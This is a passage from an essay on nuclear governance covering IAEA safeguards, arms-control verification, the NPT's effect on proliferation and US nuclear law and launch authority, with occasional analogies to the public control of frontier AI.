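- Members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material (Article III).
- In return, every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to help others do so should help (Article IV).
- All members must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI).
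- A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests (Article X).

IAEA inspectors do not count the bombs of any nuclear power. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and it doesn't require these five (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept inspections. They have volunteered some civilian plants, and the IAEA checks a selection of them, as Nuclear Engineering International describes in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and inspectors there see only the particular items that their governments have agreed to submit.

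The treaty leaves nuclear industry under national control and relies on inspections to catch misuse. Lilienthal's group had rejected this arrangement, an irony noted in a local history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant in Tennessee. The treaty avoided the Soviet objection of 1946 by letting the powers that already had bombs keep them.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping, with physical checks to make sure that the books are honest. In a country that has joined the treaty without nuclear weapons, the process runs roughly as follows:

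1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that hold it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts. If it starts a period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If a physical count finds 108 kg, the missing 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", which may be theft, measurement error or residue in the pipes.
3. The IAEA puts seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, so that inspectors don't have to measure everything again on each visit.
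4. Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with what is there. They count fuel assemblies, weigh cylinders, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories.
5. If they can't resolve a discrepancy, the IAEA's director general reports it to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors. The Board can find the country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council.

Inspections are designed to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the official definition, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacturing. Inspectors also have to detect a loss quickly enough. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the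 time allowed should roughly match the time a prepared state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts | IAEA goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
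| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the two most dangerous materials, a state that had prepared everything else could finish a weapon before inspectors were due to notice. Metal takes about seven to ten days, less than the table gives.

Material accounting is also less reliable at large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent. The normal error is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and accounting alone could not distinguish a theft of that size from a measurement error. Balancing the accounts every month would reduce the error on each balance to about 7 kg, but a patient government could then take a little each month. Seals and cameras partly make up for this weakness, because it is much easier to show that nobody opened a door than to weigh everything behind it.

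### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year during the 1980s. They found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the government had never declared, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. They used several methods, including electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned.

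The IAEA learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. That June, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying the separators out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash plan to make a single bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to finish between inspections.

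The accounting had worked as designed, but Iraq had declared only part of its nuclear work. The IAEA's standard agreements already allowed special inspections outside declared sites, but the agency had never used them to look for a secret site. In 1992 its Board confirmed that it could, and states agreed to submit the designs of new plants before building them. The agency also began to use intelligence from member states and to wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone.

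In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts this extra agreement must report on its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, as well as on its nuclear material. Inspectors may visit other locations on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at a nuclear site. But the protocol is voluntary. According to an IAEA brochure from about 2021, 136 states had one in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, and funding had not kept pace with the work.

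These changes make a hidden programme harder to run but can't rule one out. While a treaty member, Libya bought centrifuge parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It gave up the programme in 2003, after Western intelligence services had tracked the purchases and intercepted a shipment. Inspectors arrived only afterwards.

### Checking the superpowers' arsenals

Agreements between nuclear powers need a different kind of verification from IAEA inspections. IAEA inspectors look for diversion of civilian nuclear material within a country. Under an arms control treaty, governments monitor each other's weapons using whatever methods they have negotiated. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) criticizes people who apply nuclear history to AI for often confusing the two.

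In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban would require on-site inspections. The United States had once wanted as many as twenty a year and had come down to seven, while Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept and how many foreign inspectors, who might also be spies, it could tolerate.

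A rough calculation supports Daley. Suppose that sixty unexplained tremors occurred in the Soviet Union each year, that the Americans chose at random which ones to inspect, and that inspectors always detected a test if one had caused the tremor. If one of the tremors was a secret test, three inspections would have a 5 percent chance of catching it, and seven would have a 12 percent chance. If ten were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 43 percent with three inspections and 74 percent with seven. Seven inspections would have been better against a long series of tests, but neither number would have been likely to catch a single one.

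The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed with Britain in August 1963, prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from outside. It does not cover underground tests, and the superpowers carried out well over a thousand more of them. Detection has since improved greatly. A worldwide network of sensors easily picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, which was weaker than a thousand tons of TNT. Yet the comprehensive ban that the network was built to monitor has not taken effect, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

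The first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites to check compliance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. On-site inspection came later, when Mikhail Gorbachev was ready to accept it. Under a 1987 treaty that abolished a class of ground-launched missiles, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

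New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with the location and identifying number of each. Between those exchanges they notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status. Each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year to check the lists.

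On a typical visit to a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count the objects without seeing their design. If the hosts said one of the objects was not a warhead, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector. The procedure eased the old problem that inspections meant to reassure could also be used for spying. Since the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would pick, they had reason to report the count accurately for every missile.

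The two countries had carried out 328 of these inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. There had been no visits since March 2020, first because of the pandemic and then because Russia refused to restart them during its war in Ukraine. No technical problem had stopped them. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this to the war and to American worries that the limits left too few weapons to deal with both Russia's arsenal and China's growing one. Russia has offered to respect the old limits for another year. But without data exchanges or visits, the United States would have to check that promise mainly by satellite, which can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile.

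### Did the treaty slow the spread of the bomb?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the treaty helped, because Kennedy was warning about what might happen if governments did nothing, and they did many things besides writing a treaty.

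The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, notes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is true in a narrow sense. North Korea left the treaty before it tested a bomb, but it had secretly separated plutonium while it was a member.

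Simple comparisons of members with non-members are misleading because states choose whether to join. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 90 have no interest in the bomb and all of them join the treaty. Of the ten that are tempted, five join and five stay out, and two from each group start a weapons programme. About 2 percent of members then start a programme, compared with 40 percent of non-members. The treaty appears to cut the rate by a factor of nineteen, but it has no effect in this example because tempted countries start programmes at the same rate whether or not they join.

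Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each government's preferences from its record of joining or avoiding international agreements, much as political scientists estimate a legislator's views from a voting record. They then compared treaty members with non-members that seemed to have similar preferences. States that had ratified the treaty were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons, so the result did not come only from peaceful states signing up.

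Other researchers have been less sure. Fuhrmann and Lupu list thirteen quantitative studies in a survey of the field, which the think tank's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own method relies on a government's record on other agreements to show what it wants for its security, but a state with a dangerous neighbour could sign most treaties and still want a bomb. There are also very few non-members left to compare with members, since almost every country except Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan had joined by 2000.

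American protection is an obvious rival explanation. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had the industry to build nuclear weapons and enemies that might have justified them, but the United States had promised to defend all three. It also attached threats to that promise. Gene Gerzhoy argued in a 2015 article that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because the United States might otherwise have withdrawn its troops.

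Ratifying the treaty did not by itself stop South Korea's nuclear weapons programme. South Korea ratified it in April 1975 but kept trying to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. It cancelled the purchase early the next year, after American officials had threatened both the alliance and its loans for civilian reactors. Taiwan, which had also signed the treaty, gave up similar work under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988.

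Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that economic sanctions have a better record than it appears, because they deterred some countries from ever starting a nuclear weapons program. States that depended on American trade and aid knew they risked sanctions, and most never started. Sanctions failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea from building bombs, but the states that started programs were the ones willing to endure them.

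These explanations overlap with the treaty's influence more than they compete with it. Allies and customs officers can apply pressure only after someone notices a suspicious plant, and safeguards often provide the evidence. A treaty violation also makes it easier to persuade other governments to join in. The treaty has probably had some effect of its own and a larger one in combination with American power. A similar treaty for AI would therefore probably be less effective without a comparable enforcer.

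### Detection without enforcement

The IAEA can report violations but can't stop them. Inspections failed in Iraq before 1991 and in Libya before 2003, because outsiders did not know enough in time. In North Korea, the failure was mainly one of enforcement.

North Korea opened its plants to inspectors in 1992 and said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples showed it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, which might have revealed the true quantity, and North Korea refused. In April 1993, within a year of the first inspections, the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty, because China opposed sanctions. The United States considered bombing the plant, but a war could have killed very large numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean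 artillery.

Washington instead negotiated a freeze in 1994, and inspectors watched the plant for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and repeatedly tightened them, but North Korea already had nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia used its veto to shut down the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions. Baruch had recognised this problem in 1946 when he insisted that no great power should be able to shield a violator, though his demand was probably unachievable at the time.

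Inspectors can't stop a powerful state from ignoring their findings. In March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded about two weeks later. American investigators afterwards confirmed that the inspectors were right and that the programme had ended in 1991.

Both kinds of failure occurred in Iran. It hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Years of sanctions and negotiation led to a 2015 agreement under which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted unusually close inspection. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran then broke the limits one after another, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to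 weapons grade.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. That day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The United States joined the attack, and strikes hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began in February 2026.

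The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It also ended inspectors' continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of seals, recordings and measurements they use to track material. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from the day of the first strikes. At 60 percent enrichment, about 42 kg contains one significant quantity, so the missing stock might be enough for ten bombs if Iran could enrich it further.

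Iran and the United States signed a preliminary peace deal in June 2026. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to follow, but Tehran insisted that they wait for a final settlement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By November, inspectors had still not seen any of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at an undamaged power station.

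Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming his country for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). His argument is reasonable for June 2025 but much weaker for the seventeen months since, when the agency has said that its inspectors are ready to return. Still, a government that expects more air strikes has an obvious motive to hide its remaining uranium, because an attacker could use an inspector's report to choose targets. Khrushchev worried that inspectors would act as spies for much the same reason.

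The dispute also helped prevent the treaty's 2026 review conference, which ended in May, from agreeing on a text. It was the first time that three review conferences in a row had failed (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball 2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. A paragraph on North Korea had already been removed, apparently because Russia opposed it.

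The treaty's 191 members remain legally bound by it, and none has followed North Korea in withdrawing. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals from the draft. That cooperation may be the more worrying sign for the original bargain. The United Nations account, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists references to a successor to New START and to no first use among the deletions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five governments afterwards that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep renouncing the bomb if the five did not disarm.

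## Nuclear weapons under constitutions, statutes and courts

Treaties mostly bind governments to one another, but advocates of public control often have domestic law in mind. No American company may own an atomic bomb, and anyone who builds one can go to prison for life. Advocates infer from such rules that law governs nuclear weapons and could govern advanced AI too. The United States is the best place to test this because it has had the weapons longest and its courts have heard many cases about them.

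### A public monopoly

At the end of the Second World War the US Army ran the whole atomic programme and backed a bill that would have left soldiers with much of the control. Scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against it, and Congress turned to a bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. McMahon's first version stressed research and openness, but late changes added harsh penalties for disclosing secrets, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in The President and the Bomb, a document collection started by the historian Alex Wellerstein.

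President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, which became the only owner of every plant able to produce enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb. The Commission also took ownership of the material and compensated its previous owners. Nobody could transfer mined uranium in significant quantities without a licence. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for atomic weapons, and had to report such inventions to the Commission.

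The Act let the Commission hire contractors, rather than use civil servants, to run its publicly owned plants, provided the contractors accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. The University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for decades, and a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran another, Sandia, until 1993. A government that took over frontier AI could likewise let the engineers stay employed by their current companies.

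Congress wanted the bomb to have one owner, but it also put limits on that owner. The president had to approve weapons production at least once a year. Commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress also wanted competition in any civilian industry that followed, so the Commission had to refuse a licence for peaceful uses, or attach conditions to it, if it might foster a private monopoly.

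A second law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, made the industry possible by letting companies own and run reactors under licence, though the government kept title to their fuel until 1964. The Commission now had to both promote and regulate the industry, which critics thought it did badly. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974 and gave the job of regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new body's independence has since come into doubt. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason, although the statute still lists the three grounds for removal set in 1946.

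Neither change let private owners have weapons. Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, bars anyone from knowingly helping to develop, make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon, inside or outside the United States, except in the government's programme. Congress widened the ban in 2004 to cover people who possess a weapon and threaten to use it, and set a minimum sentence of 25 years.

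The claim that law governs nuclear weapons is correct about possession. But the ban on private possession mostly forbids something that hardly anyone could do, because a private bomb-maker would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard. A similar ban on powerful AI models would apply to many people who already have the hardware and may already have a copy.

### Secrets that nobody stole

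The 1946 Act was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information, according to *Security Classification of Information*. It applied to "restricted data", which meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, except what the Commission chose to release. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even somebody who has never worked for the government, whereas an ordinary military secret is secret only because an official has classified it. Under the 1946 Act, a person who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

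The main court test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, factory tours and interviews. American courts almost never block publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

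In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. He reasoned that wrongly silencing *The Progressive* would seriously breach its rights, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The magazine appealed, but before the court could rule, a Madison newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, set out much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine ran the article that November.

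No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with help from Morland's article. Anyone who tried would first have needed a working atomic bomb to set it off, so Judge Warren's fear looks exaggerated in hindsight. The born-secret rule is still law, and no appeals court has decided whether the Constitution allows it to cover a private person's own deductions. Warren's injunction became useless once someone else published the information. An order barring a company from releasing a model's weights would also become useless if someone else published them, and anyone who downloaded the weights would have the working system rather than just its principle.

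### Who pays for an accident

In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for only about $60 million, and companies refused to build without a limit on what they might owe. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst imaginable accident would cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for any one accident at $560 million, most of it public money. That would have covered about 8 percent of the damage in the study's worst case.

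People who lived near two planned power stations in the Carolinas challenged the cap on liability for nuclear accidents, and a federal judge agreed with them. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It held that Congress could reasonably limit liability to get a private industry started, and noted that Congress had promised to take further action if damages from an accident exceeded the cap. Congress has since raised the cap to roughly $16 billion. By limiting liability, the law moved part of the risk from the companies to the people living near their plants.

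In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against the nuclear industry. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory technician and union activist at Kerr-McGee's plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment, and a few days later she died in a car crash on her way to meet a reporter. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could punish a breach of nuclear safety, but the Court decided by five votes to four that federal law did not rule out punitive damages under state law. The company later settled for $1.38 million.

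The government itself has been much harder to sue. It exploded about a hundred bombs above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and people downwind blamed the fallout for their cancers. In *Allen v. United States*, a trial judge found for ten of the first twenty-four plaintiffs in 1984. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because federal law protects the government from claims for damages over its policy choices. The court did not decide whether fallout had caused the cancers. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990, let it lapse in 2024, and revived and expanded it in July 2025.

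This is an awkward result for advocates of public ownership. A company had to answer to a jury after its plutonium contaminated one employee, but the state, which had exposed far more people, did not. The state's victims had to wait for Congress to offer them money, and some died before it did. If the state owned frontier AI, people it harmed might lose the right to sue unless Congress expressly restored it.

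### Washington and the states

California passed a law in 1976 that blocked new nuclear reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but held that states could still decide which power stations they needed and could afford. The Court upheld the moratorium because it accepted California's explanation that unsolved waste storage might make reactors a bad investment, though the same moratorium would have been unlawful if the state had given safety as its reason.

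Outsiders can also find it hard to get a court to review a licence. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Texas could not challenge a federal licence for a private nuclear waste store in the state, because Texas had not been a party to the licensing proceedings.

### Suits that the courts turned away

Courts have been far more reluctant to judge what a government does with its own nuclear weapons. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, sued the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, in 1958 to stop nuclear tests in the Pacific. The courts dismissed *Pauling v. McElroy*, partly because the plaintiffs shared the danger with the rest of humanity. Taken literally, this means the more people a test endangers, the harder it is for any of them to sue. The plaintiffs in *Duke Power* avoided this problem because they lived near particular power stations.

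A group of British women camped outside the air base at Greenham Common to protest the arrival of 96 American cruise missiles. With two members of Congress, they asked a court in New York to stop the deployment, arguing that it made nuclear war more likely and took the decision away from Congress. The judge dismissed *Greenham Women v. Reagan* in 1984 under the political question doctrine, which American courts apply to disputes that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president, or that judges have no workable standard for deciding. To rule for the women, the court would have had to find that the missiles raised the risk of war, while the government maintained that they lowered it.

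Clifford Johnson, who managed computer systems at Stanford University, objected to the policy of launching missiles on warning of an attack. He argued that the policy left so little time for a decision that the warning computers were in effect making it. Courts dismissed his suits as well.

Canada's Supreme Court reasoned differently in *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen* (1985), a challenge to cruise missile tests over Canadian territory. It held that judges could review a cabinet decision about defence, but rejected the claim because nobody could prove that the tests made nuclear war more likely. Removing the political question doctrine would therefore not have been enough for the Greenham case to succeed. Courts are used to deciding whether one event caused another, but they have no good way to measure a change in the risk of war.

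Secrecy can also limit what courts can decide. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), opponents of a naval depot wanted the Navy to publish a study of the environmental effects of keeping nuclear weapons there. The Supreme Court refused to order one. Because the Navy would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons at the depot, no judge could determine whether it had broken the law.

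At least one court has ruled on the actual use of nuclear weapons. Five survivors of the 1945 bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki sued the Japanese government, which had given up its citizens' claims against the United States in the peace treaty. In *Shimoda* (1963), the Tokyo District Court found that the bombings had violated international law, but it dismissed the suit because individuals had no right to compensation under that law.

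### One person's decision

No American statute specifies who may fire a nuclear weapon, although statutes set out in detail who may build one. The Congressional Research Service traces the president's power to fire them to his constitutional role as commander in chief. People often cite the 1946 Act instead, because it lets him direct the delivery of weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary", but The President and the Bomb points out that this clause is about physical custody of the weapons. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, but it does not directly address who may fire nuclear weapons, as the think tank Brookings (2020) notes in a guide to nuclear command.

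The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. Truman gave no written approval for the bombing of Hiroshima. The secretary of war approved the order, and a wartime agreement also required Britain's consent, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb). On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that the next bomb was "not to be released on Japan without express authority from the President". *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, dates the formal rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. President Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the arrangement, and that "History had given him this power".

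An order would go roughly like this:

1. The president chooses an option, usually after a conference with advisers, though he doesn't have to consult anyone.
2. An official checks that the order really comes from the president.
3. Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, passes the order to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers.
4. The crews confirm that the message is authentic and launch. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order.

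Because officers must refuse an illegal order, *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021), from the think tank CNAS, rejects the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons however they like. Robert Kehler, who used to run Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first ask a president who called without warning what was going on. But only a few senior officers could ask that. A missile crew in a bunker sees an authentic order and has no way to know what prompted it.

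Officers are less likely to refuse a launch order during a war. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate, and so could be lawful, if it would demonstrably save 170 million Americans. The officers given the order would have to decide whether they accepted that reasoning, with lawyers advising them if there was time. Weaver isn't very worried about a president going mad in peacetime, but he thinks the system gives little protection against one who is erratic during a war.

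Officials have sometimes tried to add their own checks. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told commanders to consult him or the secretary of state if President Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, gave similar instructions in January 2021. Neither man had the legal power to stop an order. Most presidents have restrained themselves. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each president handled the responsibility, finds that they were generally horrified by the war plans and tried to avoid using the weapons. This is reassuring evidence of those presidents' character, but it doesn't show that the law restrained them.

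### Congress and the war with Iran

Whether the president needs Congress's permission to use nuclear weapons depends on what he is responding to. Mary DeRosa, a former White House lawyer, distinguished three situations in *Risky Business*, a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank. A president may answer a nuclear attack at once, because the Supreme Court has recognised a power of self-defence. A nuclear response to a conventional attack is "a little hazier", though self-defence probably covers it. The argument for requiring Congress's approval is clearest when the president wants to strike first at a threat that has not yet become an attack.

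The 2026 war with Iran shows how well such a requirement might work in practice. Congress never authorised the war, which began in February. Under a 1973 law, the War Powers Resolution, a president must end unauthorised hostilities after sixty days unless Congress extends the time. At the deadline, Trump told Congress that it did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", although his letter also made clear that the war might be far from over (PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026)). Congress then passed a resolution to end the hostilities, its first successful use of that part of the law in 53 years. In July the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) and its allies complained that the administration was escalating instead.

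The resolution was legally weak because Congress passed it without sending it to the president for signature, and the Supreme Court held in 1983, in an immigration case, that Congress cannot bind the executive that way. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that after another attempt in Congress failed in September, NIAC Action, an Iranian-American group, asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional. A 1990 case offers the group some hope. A federal judge refused to rule on the coming Gulf War because only a minority of Congress had objected, but he indicated that a court might act if a majority did. Judges could still decide that a private group is the wrong plaintiff.

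Congress's surest power is over money. On 1 December three senators proposed to cut off funds for the war (Currie (2026), in *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding*). Even a successful cutoff takes months, which is too slow to prevent a nuclear strike that takes minutes. During the war, the main public assurance against a nuclear strike was the president's word. "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to," Trump said in October, according to Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). Within three weeks the commentator Tucker Carlson warned that Trump might use nuclear weapons, and Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026) reports calls from left and right for a firmer promise and for Congress to step in.

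By contrast, Congress has a formal role before the United States exports a reactor. In September 2026 it was in a 90-day review of an agreement on civil nuclear projects in Saudi Arabia, as ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) describes.

### Bills to limit a first strike

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill, most recently in January 2025, that would require Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. Had it been law, the president would have needed a vote in Congress to launch a nuclear attack on Iran in 2026. In May 2025 Representative Scott Peters proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman had earlier suggested requiring certification from both the defence secretary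 and the attorney general, except when the country was under attack. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher notes that few members of Congress have signed on to such bills.

Opponents say limits would slow the response to an attack and so weaken deterrence, a concern experts raised in a CSIS discussion of such proposals. Knight-Boyle adds that lawyers could argue about when an attack is imminent, that an unelected official would get a veto over an elected one, and that Congress may lack the power to tell a commander in chief which weapons to use in a war already under way.

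The objection about speed is much weaker if a second official must approve only first strikes rather than every launch. Suppose that a president would order an unjustified first strike in one crisis out of a hundred, and that a second official would go along with it one time in ten. Requiring both to agree reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the rule also covered retaliation, and each person had a 5 percent chance of being dead or out of reach, the chance of no response would rise from 5 percent to almost 10. Limiting the rule to first strikes avoids that increase. The benefit depends on the second official's independence, though, and a defence secretary owes his job to the president. Congress is more independent, but it is much slower and tends to leak secrets.

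Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best system available while nuclear weapons exist, and sees this as a reason to abolish them. She reaches this conclusion by looking for a replacement without serious drawbacks, but sole authority has serious drawbacks too. Requiring the president to ask someone else first, only for pre-emptive strikes, would probably be an improvement, since a president who has time to plan such a strike generally has time to ask.

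Congress's defence act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The provision guards against handing the president's decision to a machine, but still leaves it with one person. In China, authority similarly rests with one person, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

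### Dahl and Scarry

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that the problem went beyond the launch order. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had handed nuclear policy to a small group of specialists and had in effect accepted guardianship, Plato's idea that those who know best should rule. Dahl accepted that specialists know more about missiles, but he denied that this gives them authority over the moral choices in nuclear strategy, such as how many foreign civilians it is acceptable to kill to protect one's own. He also thought that voters had not really delegated these choices, since they had hardly discussed them. He later proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens might study a difficult issue for a year and report their conclusions.

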